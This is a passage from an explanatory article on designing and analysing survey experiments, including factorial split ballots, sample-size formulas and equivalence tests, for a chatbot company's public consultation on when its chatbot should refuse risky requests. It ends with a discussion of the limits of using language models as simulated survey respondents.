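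Interviews can't show how far a wording shifts the results, though. Before the Electoral Commission recommended its new EU referendum question, two polling companies had used split ballots to measure the effect of a similar change, according to Number Cruncher's *UK EU referendum*. ICM found an 18-point lead for "Yes", but a 10-point lead for "remain" when the question was close to the one voters eventually saw. ComRes found leads of 27 and 18 points respectively. The same side led with both wordings, but its lead was 8 or 9 points smaller with the second.

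Neither poll is strong evidence on its own. If each half had about 500 people, the margin of error on the change in the lead would be around 11 points. The close match between the two polls makes a real effect more likely. Leave won the 2016 referendum by less than four points, so an effect of this size could matter in a close vote, although a long campaign may weaken the effect.

### Testing three features with one sample

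The company's two drafts differ in three features, each with two forms, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible versions. A factorial design tests all eight. The company randomly assigns 430 people to each, or 3,440 in total.

To measure the effect of the introductory sentence, the company compares the 1,720 people who saw one sentence with the 1,720 who saw the other. Each category set and each order appears equally often in the two groups, so these can't explain a difference between the groups. It then divides the same 3,440 people by category set, and again by order, to measure those effects. Three separate experiments with the same precision would need 10,320 people.

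Comparing only the two complete drafts would be simpler, but they differ in all three features. The effects of those differences could cancel out and make the drafts look interchangeable.

### How many people a test needs

Naqvi and colleagues give the standard formula for comparing two proportions. The number of people needed on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

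where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who agree. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size. To detect 50% against 55%, the company needs 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per version. In the factorial design, this is the number on each side of a comparison, so the company's 1,720 are enough.

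Planning for effects as large as those in famous experiments would be a mistake. If the company expected a shift from 37% to 73%, as in the question about communist reporters, the formula would give a sample of only 26 people per version. Naqvi and colleagues recommend treating published effects as upper limits, because striking results are more likely to be published. They also warn against using a small pilot to estimate the size of an effect.

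Many organisations can afford to test questions on only about 1,000 people. *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* describes how NORC, an American research organisation, can test new questions in 7 to 10 business days using a survey of 1,000 adults that it runs twice a month. With 500 people in each half of a split ballot, and opinion evenly divided, such a test can reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points but would probably miss a difference of five.

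In one of NORC's experiments, people reported how much time they spent on social media. Half chose from a scale that ran from "½ hour or less" to "more than 2½ hours", and the other half from a scale that began at "2½ hours or less". People given the lower scale reported less use. NORC could compare the two groups because both scales divide at 2½ hours. The chatbot company also needs a common point of comparison, so both sets of categories contain the same six requests.

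NORC sells access to this survey but recommends interviews or pilot tests when time and money permit, since an interviewer can notice hesitation or confusion. A company that can afford to survey only 1,000 people could interview a dozen first, then split the sample between versions that differ only in the feature the rival drafters dispute most.

### What interactions cost

An interaction occurs when the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, the phrase "can lead to harm" might raise support for refusal by 12 points when dangers to other people come first, but by only 6 points when dangers to the user come first. The interaction would be the difference between these two effects, 6 points.

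Detecting an interaction takes a much larger sample than detecting a main effect, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Estimating an interaction means comparing four groups instead of two, each half as large, so the standard error doubles. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, the ratio of the effect to its standard error is a quarter of what it was, and the sample has to be 4², or 16, times as large to make up for it. The company would need about 50,000 people to detect an interaction of 2.5 points with the same power as a main effect of 5 points.

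The factor of 16 depends on that assumption about size. An interaction as large as the main effect requires only four times the sample, and one twice as large requires no increase.

A study with 80% power for the main effect has only about 10% power for an interaction half as large. When such a study finds a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. The company should therefore treat any interaction in its data as tentative and not base a rule on it. It should still publish all eight results, because a wording could raise support under one set of categories and lower it under the other, yet have an average effect of zero.

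### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show neutrality

Suppose a less careful company tests the two introductory sentences on 100 people each, and 62% and 54% respectively want the chatbot to refuse. The gap is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 14. The company announces that wording had no effect because the difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 22. Smaller tests are less likely to detect a real difference, so a company with weaker evidence would find it easier to call its consultation neutral.

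Researchers make the same mistake. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) cites a review of the *Journal of Applied Psychology* which found that in about 38% of articles with non-significant results, the researchers concluded that there was no effect.

An equivalence test assumes there is a meaningful difference unless the data rule it out. The company chooses a margin, here five points either way, and tests whether it can rule out both a difference of +5 or more and a difference of −5 or less. It can claim equivalence only if it rules out both. In practice, the company can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% risk of error at its own end.

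Lakens's formula for the number of people per version is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / d²,

where d is the margin divided by the standard deviation of the answers. When about half of people agree, the standard deviation is 0.5, so five points is a d of 0.1 and the company needs about 1,710 people per version. That is why it chose 1,720 a side. The table compares the two kinds of test at 80% power.

| Size of difference | People per version to detect it | People per version to rule it out |
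|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,350 | 4,760 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 1,710 |
| 10 points | 385 | 430 |
| 15 points | 170 | 190 |

The last column assumes that the true difference between the versions is zero. If it were two points, the company would need about 3,440 people per version to show that it was below five.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample is large enough to test for. This would be a poor rule for a consultation. With 100 people per version, the margin would be about 21 points, so a company could call two wordings equivalent even though one might add 20 points to the company's preferred answer.

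Two wordings that are slanted in the same direction would also pass an equivalence test.

### When the percentages move but the decision holds

The company runs its eight versions. The table shows the share who want the chatbot to refuse.

| Categories | Order | "Can lead to harm" | "Mean no harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, crime, privacy | Dangers to the user first | 68% | 58% |
| Health, crime, privacy | Dangers to others first | 70% | 61% |
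| The user, other people | Dangers to the user first | 67% | 59% |
| The user, other people | Dangers to others first | 71% | 62% |

The lowest figure is 58%, with a margin of error of just under 5 points, so a majority prefers refusal in every version and the rule requires the company to refuse. Averaging across the other features gives each feature's effect.

| Feature | Difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
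|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 0.5 points | −2.2 to 3.2 | Smaller than five points |
| Order | 3 points | 0.3 to 5.7 | Unresolved |
| Introductory sentence | 9 points | 6.3 to 11.7 | A clear effect |

The result for order is unresolved. The 95% interval, from −0.2 to 6.2 points, includes zero, and the 90% interval extends past five points, so the company can't claim that order matters or that it doesn't. A very large study could produce a fourth outcome, in which a difference of two points is clearly above zero but also clearly smaller than five.

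The company should report that 58% to 71% of people wanted refusal, depending on the version, and that changing the introductory sentence changed support by about nine percentage points.

The rule about every version is hard to meet. Even if true support were 60% in all eight versions, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one result would be too close to 50% to count. The company should plan for this, for example by promising to collect more answers for all eight versions if it happens.

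The five-point margin and the decision rule can also give different results. The introductory sentence clearly failed the equivalence test, but it didn't affect the decision, because support was far above half. If support had been near 52%, even a three-point effect could have changed the decision.

### When the ranking flips

The second question asked which request the chatbot should be strictest about. This time the categories matter.

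| Request | Health, crime, privacy | The user, other people |
|---|---|---|
| Find a stranger's address | 31% | 24% |
| Get past a Wi-Fi password | 25% | 29% |
| Combine recreational drugs | 18% | 20% |
| Disable a car alarm | 11% | 11% |
| Pick a lock | 8% | 9% |
| Fast for two weeks | 7% | 7% |

Addresses rank first when they have their own heading, but Wi-Fi passwords rank first when the two share one. With 1,720 people in each column, both leads exceed their margins of error of about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

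Averaging the columns would put addresses ahead, 27.5% to 27%. The company shouldn't use that average to name a winner, since the half-point lead depends on how many people it assigned to each set of categories. It can report that the same two requests came first and second under both sets, with drugs third, and that the order of the top two depended on the headings. It could then write both rules at once, or choose one for its own reasons.

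The company can fix the form of its conclusions before it sees any data:

| Result | What to report |
|---|---|
| Every version supports the same decision | The decision, with the lowest and highest percentages |
| Versions support different decisions | Each decision and the versions behind it, then the company's own reasons for choosing |
| The top item changes | The items that stay near the top, with no single winner |
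| A version is too close to the threshold | "Unresolved", with the margin of error |
| The test can't rule out a difference that matters | The confidence interval, without the words "no effect" |

It should also publish the exact text of all eight versions, the number of people who saw each, the changes it made after the interviews, and the decision rule with its date. An outsider could then apply a different rule to the same results.

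### How a test can mislead

Including the rival drafts makes it harder for a company to guarantee a stable result by testing only trivial variants, such as "refuse" against "decline". The company could also add a ninth version with a loaded sentence, such as one about a burglary, and exclude its results from the decision. If that version hardly changed the answers, people probably had firm views or weren't reading. Either would affect how much the company could conclude from the other eight.

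Choosing a version after seeing the results is a more serious failure. If true support were exactly 50% in all eight versions, the highest result would still average about 53% by chance. A sponsor could publish that version and announce a majority. The simplest protection is to publish the versions and the rule before the test starts. The company may still correct an item that people misunderstood, but it should correct it in every version and rerun the test.

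Testing many questions raises the chance of false alarms. The overall question and a separate rating for each of the six requests would make seven questions, or 21 tests with three features. If no feature had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 66% chance of at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 21 tests, the company would need about 3,000 people on each side to detect a five-point difference, almost twice as many as before.

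A strict correction protects against claiming an effect that isn't there, but it also makes a test more likely to miss a real one, which benefits a company that wants to look neutral. It would be better to name one main question in advance, test it at the usual 5% level, and give confidence intervals for the rest.

### Language models as respondents

A company could save money by asking language models to answer as if they were members of the public. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) distinguishes exploratory uses, such as checking question wording, from replacing a human sample or forecasting how people will respond to a policy. Exploratory use is the least demanding. According to Ricottone's notes on *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), a report for AAPOR by Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, simulated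 respondents can reveal faults such as a broken skip pattern, where the software sends people to the wrong question.

Models are a poor substitute for people in the split-ballot test itself. In *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (2025), Elliott Morris compared simulated answers with a real American poll. According to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models missed the true percentages by 4 to 23 points and almost never answered "don't know". Newer models may be more accurate, but even small errors matter in a test that looks for a five-point difference.

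A model could get the percentages wrong and still respond to a change of wording as people do, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several effects from a human survey experiment, but the size of the effects varied from model to model. The company needs to know the size because its rule depends on whether support crosses a threshold.

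Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested three models on questions from an American election survey. On average, all three chose socially approved answers more often than people did. Rewriting the questions in neutral, third-person language brought two of the models closer to the human answers on average but moved the third slightly further away. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggests that question-order effects in simulated respondents can come from a model's internal workings and differ between models, releases and even system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. A simulated test might therefore find an order effect that people don't show, or miss one that they do.

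The chatbot company has another reason to use people rather than a simulated public. Developers train their models on when to refuse risky requests, so a simulated public might favour refusal partly because the company or a competitor had trained the model to refuse.
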